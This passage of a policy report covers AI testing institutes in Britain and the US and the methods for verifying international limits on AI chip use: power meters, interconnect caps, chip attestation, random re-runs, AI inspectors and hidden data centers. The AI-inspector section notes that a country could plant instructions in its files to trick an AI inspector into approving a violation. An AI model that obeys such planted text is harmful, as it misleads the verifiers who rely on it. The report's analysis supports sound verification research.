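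Britain has more to gain from a testing institute than the United States does. The leading models come mostly from American companies, and the American government already has legal power over those companies, as well as intelligence agencies that can examine models in secret. British ministers have few ways besides testing to learn about a new model before it reaches the public. Testing also lets Britain play a role in AI without building the best models. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) describes Britain's strategy as acting as an "honest broker" and calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

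AISI has closer ties to people in power too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it has had an interim director who was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises regulators, although it has no regulatory powers of its own. British ministers could also promise it several years of funding at once, while CAISI has to seek funding from Congress every year.

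CAISI's evaluations, by contrast, seem to have had little effect on the biggest American decision about AI models in 2026, the restriction of Mythos. According to Transformer, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Mythos could do, and his staff apparently tested the model days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer may favor a stronger CAISI because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports AI safety work, but other outlets also describe the center losing its independence.

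The White House intervened repeatedly during the year. In April it removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its feud with Anthropic. In May CAISI took down an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

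By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. In November the center still had no permanent director.

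Despite these interventions, the administration appeared to value testing. Its 2027 request would more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's by 28%, excluding congressional earmarks. Models like Mythos made test results more valuable, so officials with more power wanted control of them. Some administration officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

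Moving the testers closer to the president might bring them more money and influence. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Even if nobody changes the findings, keeping them secret prevents other companies and researchers from learning from them. That weakens the market-failure argument for funding the tests with public money, though the government can still use the results itself.

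AISI depends on American decisions too. It tests mostly American models, with the companies' permission, and the June order barred foreign nationals from using two of those models. Unless the US government made an exception, a similar order could shut out British testers regardless of how much funding the UK Treasury gave AISI.

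## Verifying limits on the use of AI chips

Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but not how much computing went into it or what else its developer's chips were doing. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to know both things about each other's developers. For example, if the United States and China agreed to declare any training run above a certain size, each would have to show that its chips had done only what it declared, without revealing models, data or code that the other would like to steal.

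Limits on the use of AI chips are harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests, which other countries can detect from seismic waves. Training a model and running it use the same chips for much the same arithmetic, so an inspector who counts the chips in a building learns little about how they are used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared uses of chips from undeclared ones. For declared uses, a verifier must confirm that each model came from the claimed training run and that the model, data and code meet the agreement's rules. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier must confirm that known data centers did nothing else and that no hidden ones exist. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most university research would be exempt.

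A verifier can check whether a known data center ran only its declared jobs by comparing the chip-hours those jobs used with the chip-hours available. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs used 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained. If the smallest banned training run needs 2 million chip-hours, the operator cannot have completed one in that month's unexplained hours, but seven months of unexplained hours at that rate would be enough. The operator could also claim that a declared job needed more chips than it did and use the difference. To catch this, a verifier has to know how efficiently each job could have run, which is still a research problem.

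### Power meters

A meter on a data center's electricity supply can often show whether the chips are training a model or running one. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together in large swings. When a data center answers users, requests arrive at different times, and power use is usually lower and steadier. A meter can be added to an existing building and needs no access to the code.

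According to IFP, early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial if nobody is trying to disguise them. But an operator breaking a treaty would try to, and could, for example, fill the dips in power use with meaningless calculations, which would take some extra electricity and computing time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this method to be difficult to use against a determined government. It would work better if verifiers could see the code briefly and record what honest jobs look like on those particular chips.

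They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answers to users are short, so sending them takes little bandwidth. A group that serves 10,000 people at once and sends each of them 50 words per second, at about 6 bytes per word, needs to send only 3 million bytes per second.

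Training one large model across many groups requires far more communication, because the groups must keep exchanging updates to the model. If the model has 100 billion numbers and each update takes 2 bytes per number, a full exchange is 200 billion bytes. At 3 million bytes per second, one exchange takes 18.5 hours, and a training run with 10,000 exchanges would take 21 years.

Compressing the data would make the limit less effective. If engineers could shrink each exchange to a hundredth of its size, the same 10,000 exchanges would take only 77 days. Researchers are already working on ways to train with slow connections, so inspectors might have to tighten the limit until it also interfered with ordinary service. The limit also would not stop one group from training a smaller model by itself. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this system with minor changes to existing technology,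 but inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

### Proofs from chips

Some AI chips can already report what software they are running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software, and signs the fingerprint with its secret key, as in a location check. A verifier compares the fingerprint with that of approved software. Nvidia's version is part of Confidential Computing, a feature that helps customers keep their data secret from the company that runs the data center.

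A treaty would require much stronger security. The chip would have to produce reliable evidence even when its owner was a government with skilled engineers, physical possession of the chip and a reason to falsify the results. The verifier would also have to trust the manufacturer. China might suspect a hidden flaw in an American chip, and the United States might suspect one in a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues conclude that security features built into chips could eventually give verifiers the most detailed view of how the chips are used, but that owners might have to replace their current, insecure chips.

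Adding a separate device could avoid some of that expense. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose placing a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets and disables the chip if someone breaks in. This processor could measure how much computing a training run used, or confirm that a model had passed a safety test, and report only the result. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, IFP found that most promising verification technologies still lacked working prototypes. The estimate may still be right, since it depended on someone funding the work.

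Another option is a device that copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared work. Both sides could inspect its design beforehand. The best versions would require new hardware around the chips, and nobody has yet shown how to use this traffic alone to rule out a hidden second job.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else about the model. It requires no trust in the hardware. Ammann and Dalrymple call such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI, but the cost is falling, partly because blockchain companies want similar proofs. ZPrize, a series of industry-funded competitions, paid out more than $4 million and made such calculations 2.3 to 11.3 times as fast on average, and up to 150 times as fast in one category.

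### Re-running random samples

Spot checks would work somewhat like tax audits. The operator keeps a record of every job, including its code, data and results, and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each record so that any later change can be detected. The verifier then picks a few records at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats those calculations. If the results differ from those in the record, the record may be false.

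If a fraction *f* of the recorded work breaks the rules and the verifier makes *n* random checks, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of work that breaks the rules | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of detecting banned use, the verifier needs about 3/*f* random checks, where *f* is the fraction of chip-hours spent on that use, however large the data center is. Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 chips secretly uses 5,000 of them for three months to train a banned model. This takes up 1.25% of the year's chip-hours, so 240 checks would be enough. Chips in a training run depend on one another's results, so each check might have to repeat thousands of chip-hours. Even then, the verifier would re-run only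 a small part of the site's 876 million chip-hours for the year.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will choose, that the checks are few compared with the number of records, and that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-running exposes a false record only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code and data to pass a partial re-run, and that no tests yet exist to detect this.

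Honest records can also fail the check, because chips round off their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If 1% of honest records failed, checking 240 of them would produce two or three false alarms. A verifier could ignore small differences, but this might give a cheater room to hide something.

The biggest practical obstacle is the trusted computer, because neither the United States nor China would send its code to the other's data center for checking. The two countries would have to build and guard a small data center together, so that each was sure no secrets could leave. Scher and Thiergart call this a "tall order." Random checks also cannot find work that the operator left out of the records, so they have to be combined with metering and a search for hidden sites.

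### AI inspectors

An AI model could read the other side's records and answer one agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit. Its memory could then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what was in the files. An AI inspector might also be able to check compliance with more complicated rules, such as whether a developer was carrying out the safety measures it had promised.

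Both sides would first have to trust the model. The inspected country could hide instructions in its files that trick the model into approving a violation, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and defenses. Scher and Thiergart say the method depends on favorable developments in AI. It is probably the least mature of the technical methods, although better models may make it more useful.

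### Hidden data centers

A government that wants to break an agreement may do so in an undeclared building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data center has to be before other countries are likely to miss it. They measure size in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. The building would cover only about 2,000 square meters, and few American commercial buildings of that size have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use air conditioning like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. In one test, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

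Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other countries could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try to hide its sites, other countries could not rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

How much that matters depends on the agreement. The proposals that the study reviews would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each hidden chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a hidden site would reach these limits in the following times:

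| Limit on one training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9½ months |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips is not much of a threat at the highest limit, but it could break the agreement within a month at the lower ones. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so governments may have to lower the limit over time, which would make hidden sites a bigger problem.

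Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them. This works better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Location checks can help only with chips whose owners let them respond.

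A large AI project needs engineers, technicians and builders, any of whom might reveal what satellites miss. Whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary espionage need no new technology, so governments could use them immediately. But they work only if somebody knows about the violation and is willing or careless enough to disclose it. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to start tracking large foreign collections of chips now, much as they track nuclear material.

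### A field of a few dozen people

Private donors have paid for much of this research. In 2024 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson planned to give $4.1 million to projects on AI chips that could prove how their owners were using them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Tallinn's share was $2.7 million. The largest grant, $1.2 million, was for Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for a further $2 million to $10 million in funding. Its plans covered power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, as well as location checks for enforcing export controls.

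In August 2026, Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world had spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million. That range fits the announcements by private donors, which total $6 million to $14 million. By comparison, Project Vela spent about $20 million a year on seismology in the 1960s, when a dollar bought much more.

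Milton runs Amodo and describes his essay as "talking our own book." He wants the British government to fund verification, and a low estimate helps him argue that £10 million would put Britain in the lead. But nobody seems to have published a higher estimate, and the public grants do not suggest that his is far wrong.

Milton also counts about 15 full-time engineers in the field worldwide, while IFP says that "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification. The two figures probably measure different things, because IFP does not say that all 50 are engineers or work full-time. IFP also calls its own number optimistic. The sources are not fully independent, since IFP thanks Milton for comments on its report. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May that drew over 100 researchers and engineers. But the meeting covered many ways of producing evidence about AI systems and took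 place alongside a computer security conference, so many of those present may have had other main jobs. Milton counts fewer than a dozen projects in the field, of which fewer than three have more than five full-time staff.

Companies have built the parts that customers want, but have had little reason to pay for more. Confidential Computing sells because a bank or hospital can use it to keep data private. A device that shows a foreign government how a company uses its own chips has no obvious buyer until a law or treaty requires it. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that no company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives to develop the technology alone. Milton thinks that suppliers could become very valuable because every AI data center might eventually need their equipment. Both may be right. Governments would create that market by reaching an agreement, so a supplier that invests now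 is betting that they will.

### ARIA's neighboring programs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has two programs that are described in similar terms but have different aims.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million program that uses AI to prove mathematically that important software is secure. If the software controls access to a power station, for example, a proof might show that nobody without the right key can get in. A computer checks every step of the proof. ARIA originally planned to develop AI systems with similar guarantees about their own behavior, but it canceled an £18 million machine-learning project central to this plan. In a November 2025 interview, the program's leaders said they were expanding the work to include software and hardware verification (ARIA, 2025).

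This kind of proof can show whether a program meets its specification, but not what someone else's chips have been used for. It could be useful for a treaty, because both sides would want proof that the guarantee processor's software had no hidden flaws. Nora Ammann, who leads Safeguarded AI, co-wrote the proposal for guarantee processors in a personal capacity.

ARIA's other program, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents make deals with one another. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as buying something or negotiating a contract. ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools that help agents agree on terms and check that the other side has kept to them. Some of the research is on secure links between software and the physical world, which might help with tamper-proof devices. But the program is meant to help agents cooperate when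 they can't rely on trust, not to inspect a government's data centers.

Together the two programs have £109 million, at least seven times Milton's estimate of total spending on verifying AI agreements. In May, Safeguarded AI offered each team building secure software £2.5 million to £3.5 million (ARIA, 2026). That is about as much as the donors planned to give the entire chip verification field in 2024. ARIA is evidently willing to fund difficult research on trust, but its programs have potential users who could benefit without waiting for a treaty.

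### Calls for action in 2026

In a letter on July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They were worried about AI systems that develop their successors with little human involvement. The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The letter was unusual because many of the people asking for limits worked for the companies that would have to obey them. It did not specify which tools the government should fund or how much to spend.

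Diplomats have made similarly general statements. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks in September. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. On November 23, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. None of this is a negotiation over limits on training, whereas Project Vela began after formal test-ban talks had opened.

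IFP has made the most detailed proposals for spending. It wants CAISI to lead a consortium with AI companies and philanthropists. The consortium would decide what governments might need to verify, set deadlines for the technology and pay research teams. It would also run a contest in which teams received small data centers and made mock agreements with one another. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest could expose weaknesses in the equipment before a real agreement depended on it, though IFP admits that the teams could not match the skill of a national intelligence agency.

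These teams would need hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, more than the whole field had spent by August. It suggests companies could contribute equipment. It also proposes a DARPA program to build complete prototypes and research funding from the National Science Foundation. The foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for technical problems that ordinary laboratories struggle to solve. Ammann and Dalrymple suggested in 2025 that the government could develop convincing prototypes of guarantee processors in three years for about $30 million.

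Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to set up its own verification team. The team could begin by trying to disguise training as ordinary use in a pilot that Amodo is building, then hold joint experiments with other governments in 2027. He suggests using the Isambard-AI supercomputer as a test site. Britain similarly held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

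No government appears to have started a program dedicated to verifying such limits between August and early December. The nearest measures are Britain's £18 million for hardware security research and the chip security grants that House appropriators want NIST to award. Secure chips would help with verification, but neither measure is mainly aimed at finding out what a data center computes.

### Tools or agreement first?

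Supporters of more research argue that governments will not agree to limits they cannot check. At the World Economic Forum, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would like AI development to go more slowly, but that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals would be very hard to reach. If verification tools take years to build, governments that wait for a crisis to create the political will could have none ready to use. The 1988 nuclear yield experiments followed a political agreement quickly because the instruments already existed.

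Others think politics is the real obstacle. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Countries that badly wanted an agreement could let foreign inspectors count chips, install cameras and watch the staff. Daley argues that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint. If a country believes a lead in AI will give it a lasting monopoly on power, even perfect monitoring gives it no reason to stop.

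The history of the test ban supports Daley on this point, because better seismology removed one objection decades before countries adopted a complete ban.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. Inspectors need no advanced technology to verify that a data center is switched off, because it draws almost no power. Verifying a limit that bans certain training runs but lets companies keep serving customers requires much more. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers, and that verification tools would let them reopen. Since hundreds of millions of people use AI and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, few governments are likely to accept a complete shutdown except in an emergency. New tools would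 therefore make a moderate agreement possible, though not certain.

Researchers also disagree about which limits to prepare for. Some want to start by checking that a data center runs only approved models, because this may be easier than checking that its training stays within agreed limits. Amodo's Sheffield project does this. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's money and political effort into this approach. Tools for verifying training would be harder to build but would let some training continue. With only about 15 full-time engineers, the field may struggle to do both well.

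### Better monitoring and more secrets

Governments could also refuse verification because data that reveals a violation may reveal other secrets too. Soviet leaders similarly feared that nuclear inspectors would spy. Daley thinks AI will make this problem worse. If a country limits what inspectors can see, the other side remains unsure whether it is cheating. Better analysis can reduce that uncertainty, but it can also extract more secrets from the data. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then object to the remaining uncertainty and demand still more access.

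For example, suppose a power meter records coordinated swings of 100 megawatts for 90 days. A rival could work out that about 100,000 H100s were training a model and, at the speed assumed earlier, that they performed roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agreement might already require the country to declare this. But a more detailed record could also show how often the run stopped and how well the engineers kept the chips busy, which would help the rival judge its competitor's skill.

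Privacy-preserving methods can protect some secrets during verification. If an AI inspector or guarantee processor gives only yes-or-no answers, 1,000 answers reveal at most 1,000 bits of information. A model made up of 100 billion one-byte numbers contains 800 billion bits, so nobody could steal it this way. But a single answer could reveal other important secrets, such as whether a particular data center does military work, and a government might refuse to let anybody ask that question.
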